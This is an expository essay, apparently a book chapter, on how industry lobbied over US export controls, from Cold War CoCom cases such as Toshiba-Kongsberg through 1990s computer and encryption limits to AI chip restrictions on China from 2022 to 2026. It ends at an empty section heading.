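American companies complained that their government was slower and stricter than its allies. A CoCom review added an average of 40 days to most American cases that needed one. Many executives also believed that French, German and Japanese firms evaded the rules with their governments' help. The Office of Technology Assessment found mostly anecdotal evidence for this, but agreed that the allies' own policies were more liberal.

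Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* traces how Congress responded. The Export Administration Act of 1969, which dropped the word "control" from its title, called for more trade with the Soviet bloc and made officials justify controls on goods that communist countries could buy elsewhere. In 1974 Congress set a 90-day limit for reviewing some applications, and in 1977 it tightened the deadlines. In the Act of 1979, Congress restricted the use of controls for foreign policy purposes and acknowledged that uncertainty about the rules was holding exporters back. It also adopted a Pentagon task force's advice to concentrate controls on manufacturing know-how and key equipment instead of finished products. Fred Bucy, an executive at the electronics company Texas Instruments, headed the task force.

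Business gained less from these laws than their wording suggests, because the laws still let the president decide what to control. Nixon blocked several attempts by the Commerce Department to shorten the control list, since he wanted Soviet concessions in return. Carter stopped licensing any technology exports to the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Reagan then expanded the list and gave the Pentagon more say. The invasion of Afghanistan also weakened the exporters' case, because the Soviet army used trucks from a factory that Western companies had built on the Kama River.

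### Testing the foreign availability argument

The exporters' main argument was foreign availability, meaning that buyers could get similar technology from other countries. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique of the American system, held that refusing a licence "merely denies the business to U.S. producers". That is roughly what happened after President Carter refused in July 1978 to let Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. He changed his mind the following April, but the contract eventually went to a French firm.

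The exporters' argument holds only if another country makes something about as good, in sufficient numbers, and is willing to sell it. This was often true of ordinary goods, so the exporters were right about much of the control list. The economist William Finan, in *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, reasoned that foreign substitutes are common for items of low military value and scarce for the most advanced ones. If so, controls on ordinary goods protect the country least, even though they cost exporters the most. About two thirds of the individual licence applications that the National Academies' panel sampled were for items that any CoCom member could sell to China without asking the others. An American customs officer posted abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs."

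The argument is weaker when the few countries that make an item agree to withhold it, as the nuclear suppliers tried to do from 1975. CoCom existed to arrange such agreements for other goods, but it depended on the allies agreeing about the danger.

### The Siberian gas pipeline

In 1982 the United States and its Western European allies disagreed over controls on exports to the Soviet Union. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed Moscow and barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that made American-designed equipment under licence.

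Western European governments wanted both the gas and the export orders, and several told their companies to ignore the ban. They had a good legal objection, since the United States was telling companies on their territory what to do about contracts already signed. They also had reason to think the burden unfair. Reagan had ended Carter's embargo on grain sales in 1981 under political pressure at home, so American farmers could sell to the Soviet Union while European turbine makers could not. Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions in November 1982, and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline.

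American companies did not recover so easily. Multinational Monitor (1987) reports that Caterpillar had a contract worth about $100 million for 200 pipelaying machines and could not win back its Soviet business after the sanctions ended. Its share of the Soviet market fell from 85 per cent in 1978 to about 15 per cent in 1984, and the Japanese company Komatsu took most of the lost share. General Electric kept its European customers, but its Italian and West German licensees began looking for other suppliers or planning to develop the equipment themselves. When one country imposes a control alone, it can therefore create foreign competition that later makes the control useless.

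### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The allies did agree to withhold the kind of machine tools involved in the Toshiba case. In the early 1980s a Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB wanted milling machines that could cut smoother submarine propellers. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* explains that smoother propellers make submarines quieter and so harder to track. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, had such machines, and the Norwegian state arms company Kongsberg made computer controls for them.

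According to the Christian Science Monitor, the companies got round the rules by altering four large machines to a lower standard, and Toshiba Machine described them to the Japanese trade ministry as boring and drilling machines. Kongsberg employees restored the machines to full capability after they reached Leningrad in 1983. The contract was worth $17 million. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sold four smaller machines for $10.7 million without Kongsberg, and the ministry again asked no questions.

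American officials raised the matter with the Japanese government twice in 1986, and it rejected the charge both times. It investigated only after the American press reported the story in 1987, and then admitted the violation. By then members of Congress were smashing a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Senate voted to ban all Toshiba products, which would have cost the company about $2.5 billion a year in sales.

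The ban also threatened American companies, because many used Toshiba's parts or sold its products under their own names. The Los Angeles Times' *Intense Lobbying Cools U.S. Anger at Toshiba* reports that Tektronix, Hewlett-Packard, AT&T and Compaq formed a lobbying "swat team". Tektronix, an electronics firm in Oregon, said other suppliers could not provide enough memory chips. The companies talked to legislators about American jobs and avoided working openly with Toshiba, because its name had become an embarrassment. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Corp. Paid Lobbyists Millions to Soften Sanctions* reports that Toshiba paid a single law firm $4.3 million for a year's work, and that Senator John Heinz put the cost of the whole campaign at more than $9 million.

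The law Congress passed in August 1988 barred Toshiba Machine from the American market for three years. Its parent company, Toshiba, lost only its sales to the US government for the same period. Those sales were worth $100 million to $200 million a year, and exemptions were likely to save much of that business. Toshiba thus avoided more than nine tenths of the threatened loss. A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine $15,000, about 0.05 per cent of the value of the two contracts, and gave two executives suspended sentences.

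Toshiba's defenders had a reasonable case. A full ban would have hurt innocent American buyers, and an investigation commissioned by Toshiba's lawyers found that the parent company had not been involved. The Reagan administration argued that sanctions would discourage Japan from improving its controls. Japan had already tightened its export law and doubled the number of investigators, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. But it made these changes after Congress became angry, having denied everything when American diplomats raised the matter quietly, so the threat of sanctions probably did more good than the final penalty.

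The parent company's innocence was also less certain than its lobbyists claimed. In *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an unnamed CIA analyst recalls strong but inconclusive evidence that the company had supplied electronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979, which Japan denied. The analyst also says that many in the Defense Department leaked the intelligence to argue for more spending on submarines and submarine detection.

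Those officials had a motive to exaggerate the damage. Toshiba, which had a motive to play it down, said that the Soviet Union already had similar French equipment, and a French company had sold the Soviets advanced milling machines. This makes it hard to say how much the Japanese machines contributed to quieter submarines. They would still have added to what Soviet shipyards could make, and the buyers evidently thought them worth nearly $28 million.

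### What the controls cost

Finan estimated for the National Academies that controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985.

| Component | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Lost exports to Western countries | 5.9 |
| Lost exports to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 |
| Companies' paperwork | 0.5 |
| Licences refused | 0.5 |
| Lower research spending | 0.5 |
| Lost profits | 0.5 |

The largest figure comes from a study of a single product group, analytic instruments. American officials had loosened and then tightened their interpretation of the rules for these instruments, so Finan could compare exports under each interpretation. The stricter one seemed to reduce exports by 7 to 12 per cent. He applied a 10 per cent loss to all goods sold under individual licences to CoCom countries other than Canada, and adjusted that rate, partly by judgement, for other buyers and types of licence. For the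 Soviet bloc, he assumed that American firms could have won about a tenth of a $14.4 billion market. He estimated the total loss at $7.3 billion in exports and, at 25,800 jobs per billion dollars, 188,000 jobs.

Finan called the total conservative because it left out long-term harm, such as customers who stopped trusting American suppliers. But some of his choices make it too high. He counted some money twice, because companies' research spending and profits both come out of sales. His job figure also assumes that none of the workers would have found other work. More fundamentally, Congressional Research Service (2000) points out that the economic loss is only what the country would have gained from the trade. This is usually less than the lost sales because people and machines that do not make exports can make something else.

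The estimate is more useful for showing where sales were lost. Four fifths of the lost exports would have gone to other Western countries, where buyers chose other suppliers to avoid American delays and restrictions on resale. The United States could have recovered some of these sales without letting more technology reach the Soviet Union.

Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, denounced the study and the panel that wrote it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. The panel had found the controls necessary, but wanted fewer items on the list and stronger enforcement for the rest.

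### How far the controls delayed the Soviet Union

The best evidence comes from a Soviet official, code-named Farewell, who gave French intelligence lists of the Western technology the Soviets wanted. According to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, the Soviet acquisition programme met more than 3,500 specific requests for equipment and documents from 1976 to 1980. By Soviet estimates, about 70 per cent of the items it obtained were under Western export controls. The share was the same in the early 1980s, when enforcement was stricter.

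The figure shows that the Soviet Union got around the controls, but not that they were useless, since spies concentrate on what their country cannot buy openly. The programme also met only about a third of its requirements each year, and intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union paid at least twice the market price for technology it bought illegally. The National Academies' panel concluded that controls slowed acquisition and made it more expensive but rarely stopped it completely. Nobody knows how long the controls delayed Soviet weapons, and the Soviet economy's own failings also held back its technology.

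The Pentagon tried to put a value on the benefit of the controls in 1985. Its experts selected 79 important cases from about 2,000 licence applications, most of them rejected, for exports to the Soviet bloc. They estimated that approving the 79 would have saved the Soviet Union $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year over 13 years and cost NATO about as much in extra defence spending. The Pentagon did not check whether the Soviet Union could get the technology elsewhere or make good use of it, and did not give the panel the underlying data. Even if the figures are right, they imply that about 4 per cent of the applications accounted for most of the benefit, which supports the exporters' demand for a shorter list.

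### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc collapsed. Its members wanted to trade with the former communist countries and help them join the world economy, and they closed the committee on 31 March 1994. By then, American companies were campaigning for freer exports of computers and encryption.

In July 1996 a larger group of countries, including Russia, founded a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. It now has 42 members, which share lists of weapons and dual-use goods and tell one another about some of their sales. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, and no member can veto another's sale.

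Changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's shared control lists require consensus, so a single government can still block them. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that Russia has been accused of using this power to stop updates. After Russian objections in 2022 and 2023, several members adopted matching national controls on quantum computers outside the arrangement.

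## Computer and encryption exports in the 1990s

During the Cold War, American exporters won deadlines and friendlier laws, but presidents still decided what to control. After the Soviet collapse, computer and software companies won far more. Between 1993 and 2002, the speed above which a computer needed an export licence rose almost a thousandfold, and in 2000 the government allowed sales of strong encryption to most of the world. The companies had a good case on encryption. They were also right that the computer speed limit had to rise, but the government relied too heavily on their word about how far.

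### A limit that ordinary computers outgrew

The government measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Officials calculated the processors' maximum speed from the machine's design, so it might run much slower on a real problem. A company needed an individual licence to sell a computer above the limit for the buyer's country.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Companies could sell to Western Europe and Japan without a licence, but could sell almost nothing to Iran, Iraq or Libya. Most of the argument was about tier 3, some 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers there faced a stricter limit than civilian ones until the administration merged the two limits, a change recorded in the Federal Register notice *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000).

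| Announced | Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

At the start of the 1990s, any computer capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) counted as a supercomputer. By 1997, many ordinary personal computers were faster than that.

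A fixed limit goes out of date quickly because chips improve and companies put several of them in one machine. Suppose the speed of an ordinary chip doubles every 18 months and the government sets the limit at eight times today's speed. A computer with one chip reaches the limit after three doublings, or four and a half years, while a business server with four chips reaches it after one doubling. Progress around 2000 looked even faster. Hoydysh (2000), in *Statement of Dan Hoydysh*, told the Senate that the best mass-market chip of March 1999 ran at 1,167 MTOPS and that Intel's next one, the Itanium, would run at 5,622. Four Itaniums in one server would exceed the civilian limit that the administration had announced three months earlier.

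Apple ran into the problem in the autumn of 1999, when its new G4 personal computer turned out to be too fast to sell freely in more than 50 countries. The administration had already announced a higher limit in July, but part of the change could not take effect until Congress had had six months to review it. Apple made the most of the delay. Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"* describes a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the computer and the narrator called its rivals harmless. (The G4 was never legally a munition, because the limit belonged to the dual-use rules.)

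### The computer companies' campaign

Hoydysh worked for the computer maker Unisys and spoke for the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Its members were ten companies, including IBM, Intel, Apple and Dell, and five trade associations. The coalition was about as close as politics comes to Olson's small group with a large stake. IBM's chief executive, Lou Gerstner, co-chaired it. When the administration raised the limits in August 2000, he welcomed the decision in the coalition's *CCRE Welcomes Update of Computer Export Thresholds*, and the coalition immediately warned that the new limits would soon be obsolete too.

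The coalition argued that exports paid for the research that kept American computers ahead, and that the armed forces depended on this lead. It could cite a Pentagon advisory board's finding that computer companies earned more than half their revenue abroad. It also wanted Congress to have less time to review each increase. In May 2000 the House voted 415 to 8 to cut the review period from 180 days to 60.

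Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group on nuclear arms control, gave the fullest reply. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000) records his testimony against a bill to lift export controls on any item that was on the mass market or available abroad. He read the bill as lifting controls on the precision switches that fire nuclear weapons, and even on rocket motors of the kind North Korea was selling. Hoydysh answered that the president could override such a result. Milhollin also proposed that the government publish the names of suspicious buyers, and supplied a list of 50 Chinese companies whose orders he thought should require a licence application. He said Hoydysh had told him the industry would welcome more guidance of this kind. This was a promising compromise, because a buyer's identity goes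 out of date more slowly than a chip. The bill never became law, but the limits kept rising. Senator Fred Thompson, who chaired the hearing, remarked that "all the movement seems to be on the side of the export industry".

### What the auditors found

Congress's auditors at the GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, repeatedly criticised these decisions. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) examined the 1996 limits, which rested largely on a Stanford University study. The study concluded that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be impossible to control by 1997, but GAO found no empirical evidence for this conclusion. The government had also asked for an assessment of what countries such as China could do with the machines. The study left this out because its main author found that nobody was collecting the necessary data.

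Computer export licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a customer in China or Russia was civilian, sometimes without information that only the government had. Seventeen American computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In June 1998 the Energy Department concluded that fast computers could help China's nuclear programme most, particularly under a nuclear test ban.

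GAO also checked the foreign availability argument and found it weak. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the market abroad, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. The foreign competitors that Hoydysh described two years later included Japanese, German and French companies planning to build servers around Intel's Itanium processor. American companies supplied most of the world's processors, and the United States generally did not control their export, so the American companies had helped create the competition they complained about.

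But the companies were right that the control no longer worked as intended. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), engineers could link ordinary uncontrolled computers into a cluster that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the 28,000 MTOPS limit then in force for single machines. A research centre in India had already built a cluster. Experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory cautioned that clusters were harder to run than to build, because operators had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would do automatically. Still, the limit could no longer keep that much computing power from a capable government.

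The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 is the hardest to defend. The coalition had asked for it in a letter, and President George W. Bush predicted in his report to Congress that ten named companies would soon be selling servers that fast. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them, Hoydysh's employer Unisys, was doing so. The Commerce Department had not studied foreign availability, and its officials said the industry had made its case informally. Computers up to the new limit could handle 98 per cent of the Defense Department's computing, yet the president's report included no analysis of what China or Russia might do with them.

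Keeping the old limit would have cost the industry little. In 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 applications to sell computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved 15 of them, including six for China. American companies had complained in 2000 that their rivals faced looser rules, but the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, so the American rules were now the loosest. The State Department told GAO that clustering had made control impossible. That was a reasonable argument for a different kind of control, and GAO had been asking for a study of the alternatives since 2000. By 2006 the government had replaced MTOPS with another measure of speed, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the president had not fully justified the limit.

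### Why 40-bit keys were weak

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and an eavesdropper who lacks it can try every possible key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tries a million keys a second can try them all in less than 13 days, and on average finds the right one in half that time. With a 128-bit key, the same computer would need about 10²⁵ years to try them all.

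Forty bits was the longest encryption key that an American company could normally export in mass-market software. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations to break a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers.

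The 40-bit limit came from a 1992 deal between the software industry and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Until then, nearly all software that kept messages secret had been on the munitions list, along with tanks and missiles. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that the State Department could take as long as it liked over a munition, refuse on very general grounds and ignore whether similar products were available abroad, and that no court could review its decision. The deal moved 40-bit software to the ordinary dual-use list, where officials had 120 days to decide and had to give specific reasons for a refusal. Banks could get stronger encryption for their own use, which satisfied some of the richest customers.

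The National Research Council concluded that senior intelligence officials wanted to delay the spread of encryption, which they did not expect to stop, and to use the export licensing process to learn about new products and influence their design. The controls also affected the American market. No law limited encryption inside the United States, but many companies weakened the products they sold there because they did not want to make two versions. Netscape did make two, but the strong one was hard enough to get that most Americans used the weak one.

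### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a different solution, an encryption chip for telephones called Clipper, which the NSA had designed. Its 80-bit key was far too long to guess, but the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could ask for both halves. The scheme was voluntary, and the administration hoped to encourage its adoption by buying Clipper phones itself and making them easy to export.

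The police had a legitimate interest in the Clipper chip, since a wiretap is useless if nobody can understand the call. But customers had little reason to buy a phone that the government could unlock, and foreign customers had even less. The NSA also kept the encryption method secret, so outside experts could not properly test it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the part they could test. Each Clipper phone sent a block of data that identified its key to the police, and the receiving phone checked the block with a 16-bit number. Since 16 bits allow only 65,536 values, a user could keep generating false blocks until one passed, then use the NSA's strong encryption without giving the police a way in. The administration had given up on the chip by 1996, though it kept promoting other ways of storing keys.

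Clipper united opponents who seldom worked together. Software companies stood to lose sales, cryptographers wanted to publish their research, and civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to government access to private messages. The fight was unusual in Wilson's terms because computer users, a large group with a diffuse interest in security, were on the same side as the industry, and the strongest concentrated interests on the other side were the NSA and the FBI. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to relax the export rules.

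### PGP and the Bernstein case

Some opponents made the rules look unenforceable. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal officials investigated for about three years whether he had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Printed books were exempt from the export controls, so his supporters published the program's code on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of a later version and rebuilt the program legally.

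The export rules treated code on a disk as a weapon but let the same code leave the country in a book, a distinction that was hard to explain. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995, after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. The government argued that it was controlling what the code could do, regardless of the ideas it expressed. This was a serious argument, because code runs a machine as well as informing a reader. But a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form in which programmers write and read a program, is speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 a court of appeals agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion over what a scientist could publish, without prompt review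 by a court.

The victory was less complete than people often suggest, because the ruling never became a binding precedent. The court of appeals withdrew it so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before they did. In April 2000, another court of appeals held in a similar case that source code is protected speech. The lawsuits probably mattered most as a threat, since the government risked losing the whole system if it kept fighting them.

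### The 1996 report and the end of the limits

Officials had often defended the controls by saying that the best reasons for them were secret. Congress asked the National Research Council for an independent study, and 13 of the committee's 16 members received clearance to see classified material. Those 13 concluded that the classified material was not essential to the debate. Their conclusion damaged the government's position more than another industry complaint could have. In the disputes over the atomic monopoly and the test ban, secrecy had prevented this kind of check on official claims.

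The committee recommended that the government relax the controls progressively but not abolish them, which was less than the companies wanted. It agreed that the police and intelligence agencies had legitimate needs and found that the controls had been reasonably effective for hardware. But it judged that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages", and that software and knowledge would spread whatever Washington did. It also warned that foreign companies would eventually meet the demand for strong encryption.

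President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the dual-use list in November 1996. Companies could now export 56-bit encryption if they promised that their products would include a way to recover the keys within two years. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000, and the government soon dropped the key-recovery condition. In January 2000 it removed the limit on key length for most retail products once officials had reviewed them. Programmers could post open-source encryption code online if they notified the government. Exporters still needed licences for specialised and military encryption and for some sales to foreign governments, and the embargoes on countries such as Iran and Cuba stayed in force.

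### The weak keys that stayed behind

Vermeer judges that the controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but motivated users, whom the intelligence agencies worried about most, could still get it. The delay may still have been valuable, because many targets of surveillance use whatever encryption comes with their software. How much the NSA learned from weakly encrypted messages is secret, so nobody outside the government can properly assess that benefit.

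Some of the harm from the export rules became visible only in March 2015, when researchers published an attack called FREAK. Software from the 1990s had let a browser and a website agree on weak "export-grade" keys, so that a foreign customer's browser could connect to an American site. Many programs still contained this option 15 years after it had lost its purpose. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a public wireless connection, could alter a browser's opening message so that the website offered an export-grade key. Because of a programming error, several popular browsers accepted it. Although these keys were 512 bits long, an attacker could break one by splitting a large number into its prime factors, which is much faster than trying every key. Researchers did this within hours on rented computers for about $100. The attacker could then read or change what the user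 sent.

More than a quarter of the websites that offered encryption were vulnerable, including the NSA's public site. In May a second attack, Logjam, exploited export-grade keys in another common method of setting up a secure connection. Vermeer adds that a radio standard used by emergency services had weaknesses, found in 2023, that researchers traced to the same practice.

Software makers and website owners share the blame, because they could have removed the weak option at any time after 2000. But they would not have built it without the export rules. The rules left ordinary Americans open to attack long after they stopped giving the NSA any benefit it could openly defend. The companies opposed the rules to protect their sales, and they were right that the rules made their customers less safe.

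### Fixing the rule on intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control the trade in hacking tools. European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, and Britain and France wanted to license such sales. The new rule defined "intrusion software" as software that evades a computer's defences to take data or make the machine run someone else's commands. It controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technical knowledge for developing it. It did not control the software itself, which would have made criminals of people whose infected laptops crossed a border.

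The last part caused trouble because a researcher often has to show how an attacker could use a security flaw in order to report it properly, and that demonstration can count as knowledge for developing intrusion software. Under the version the US Commerce Department proposed in May 2015, a company would have needed a licence to tell a foreign software maker about a dangerous flaw, or even to discuss it with some of its own employees. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan that autumn because of the legal uncertainty. Waiting for a licence could also have been harmful, since attackers who already knew about a flaw could use it in the meantime.

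Security companies had money at stake, and some sold tools that the rule was meant to cover. But their objection was easy to check against the text, and independent researchers and some supporters of spyware controls shared it. The Commerce Department received more than 260 comments and shelved its proposal. The United States then returned to the other members to change the international rule rather than ignore it, and brought security researchers as advisers.

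In December 2017 the members exempted information that people share to report a flaw or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the rule on systems for operating intrusion software to those that command and control it, and exempted ordinary software updates. Sales of complete spyware systems remained controlled. The United States put its own version into effect in March 2022, with further exceptions for defensive work.

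The rewrite removed most of the harm to researchers but kept controls on spyware companies, which would have preferred no rule. Governments could still approve sales. Israel, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but uses its lists in its own law, licensed exports of the spyware Pegasus to governments that used it against journalists and political opponents.

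## AI chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

In the 1990s the American government repeatedly raised its limit on the speed of computers that could be exported. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department set limits on AI chips for China, which it did not intend to raise. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said three weeks earlier that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". The main opponent of the limits was Nvidia, the California company that designs most of the chips used to train and run AI models.

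### Chips designed to fit the limits

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications, which developers spread over thousands of chips. The chips constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached limits for both. The limit for the chip's own speed was 4,800, which officials measured by multiplying the operations it could do per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the numbers it worked on. The limit for the links was 600 gigabytes per second.

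Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its links slowed to 400. It did the same with the A100's much faster successor, the H100, and sold it as the H800.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Sales to China |
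|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, then again under licence |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Considered case by case from January 2026 |

The H800 had more than three times the permitted processing score but was still legal because it stayed under the limit on the speed of links between chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote software that made up for much of the performance lost to the slower links.

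On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test of link speed. It also began to count a chip's processing score per square millimetre, to stop companies getting round the limit by selling several small, dense chips in place of a big one. Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, scored 2,368, below the 2,400 at which a chip built like it needed official clearance.

That was only about 15 per cent of the H100's score, so the H20 was a poor chip for training. But it could fetch data from its memory faster than the H100, and fetching data takes up much of a chip's time when it is answering users' questions. The limit focused on training performance, so it missed much of what makes a chip useful for running a model. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo complained about such redesigns and threatened to control the next one within a day, though Nvidia could fairly reply that it was obeying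 a limit the government had published.

The 2022 rules also restricted the equipment for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make them. The Netherlands and Japan, home to some of the most important equipment makers, adopted similar controls in 2023. These measures got less attention than the restrictions on chip sales, but they are the main reason China could not simply replace the chips it was no longer allowed to buy.

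### A worldwide rule, a ban and a share of the revenue

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through other countries. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could buy almost none. The roughly 120 countries in between each got a quota equal to about 50,000 H100 chips over three years, though trusted companies could apply to buy more.

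Nvidia attacked the rule immediately. Middle-tier countries also had a reasonable complaint, since they included Switzerland, Israel and Poland, which had done nothing to suggest they were passing chips to China. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply.

The Trump administration was stricter with China at first. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met President Trump, the administration said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales to China. Chinese officials, who said they suspected the H20 had hidden tracking or shutdown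 features, then discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia sold very few.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went much further. He said Nvidia could sell the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing score, to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25 per cent of the revenue. The Commerce Department put this into a rule in January 2026. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government arranged to collect its share as an import tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, passed through the United States for testing.

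The administration defended the H200 sales on the grounds that the chip was a generation behind Nvidia's newest design, Blackwell, which stayed off limits. That is a partial constraint. The government's share of the revenue is harder to justify as a security measure, because a chip is equally useful to the Chinese army whoever gets the money. It also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on their danger. In most of the earlier fights the government gave companies something to make a rule acceptable, whereas here the company paid the government to relax one.

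### Nvidia's case and the case against it

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (1 December 2026) reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million for looser rules, to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. He worked partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he was a longtime board member. Sources told CBS News that he spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

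This was very little money for Nvidia. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company still took in $2.4 billion in one recent quarter from sales of less advanced chips to China. The whole lobbying effort cost less than Nvidia took in from those sales in half a day. The chipmakers are close to what Olson called a "privileged" group, in which one member, here Nvidia, has so much at stake that it would pay for the whole campaign alone.

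One of Nvidia's two main arguments is that sales to China pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead, as computer makers also argued in the 1990s. The argument is weak for Nvidia in particular. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, its revenue more than doubled to $130.5 billion, including about $17 billion from China, and it spent $12.9 billion on research. Its revenue from outside China was almost nine times its research spending. For much of this period Nvidia also could not make enough chips to meet demand, so it could have sold many of the chips meant for China elsewhere.

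The other argument, that the controls help Chinese chipmakers, is better. Programmers write most AI software for Nvidia's chips, using tools that work only on those chips. As long as Chinese developers use them, they have a reason to stay with American technology. If they cannot buy them, they have to learn to use chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, which then gets the customers, money and practice it needs to catch up. Something like this happened after the pipeline sanctions of 1982, when Komatsu took most of the Soviet market share that Caterpillar lost.

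American sales of AI chips to China mostly add to China's computing power if Huawei is short of factories, and mostly keep Huawei small if it is short of buyers. Suppose Chinese companies want a million chips of a certain power and Huawei can make 300,000. If Nvidia sells them 500,000, China has 800,000 chips and Huawei still sells everything it makes. Huawei would lose sales only if Nvidia sold more than 700,000. The evidence points to a shortage of factories, since Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and Huawei's suppliers cannot buy the best equipment.

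Supporters of the controls add that China was trying to make its own chips well before 2022, and that its officials discouraged purchases of the H20 even when Washington allowed them. This shows that China does not intend to stay dependent on American chips. It may buy them until it has enough of its own, and meanwhile use them to build better AI models, including for its armed forces. The foreign availability argument is also weaker for Nvidia than it was for exporters of ordinary computers in the 1980s, because no country outside the United States sells large numbers of comparable chips.

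Supporters of the controls have commercial interests too. The AI company Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, has long argued for strict controls. In 2025 Amazon and Microsoft backed the Gain AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Both companies buy huge quantities of Nvidia's chips and would have got them sooner under the bill.

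### The allegations of November 2026

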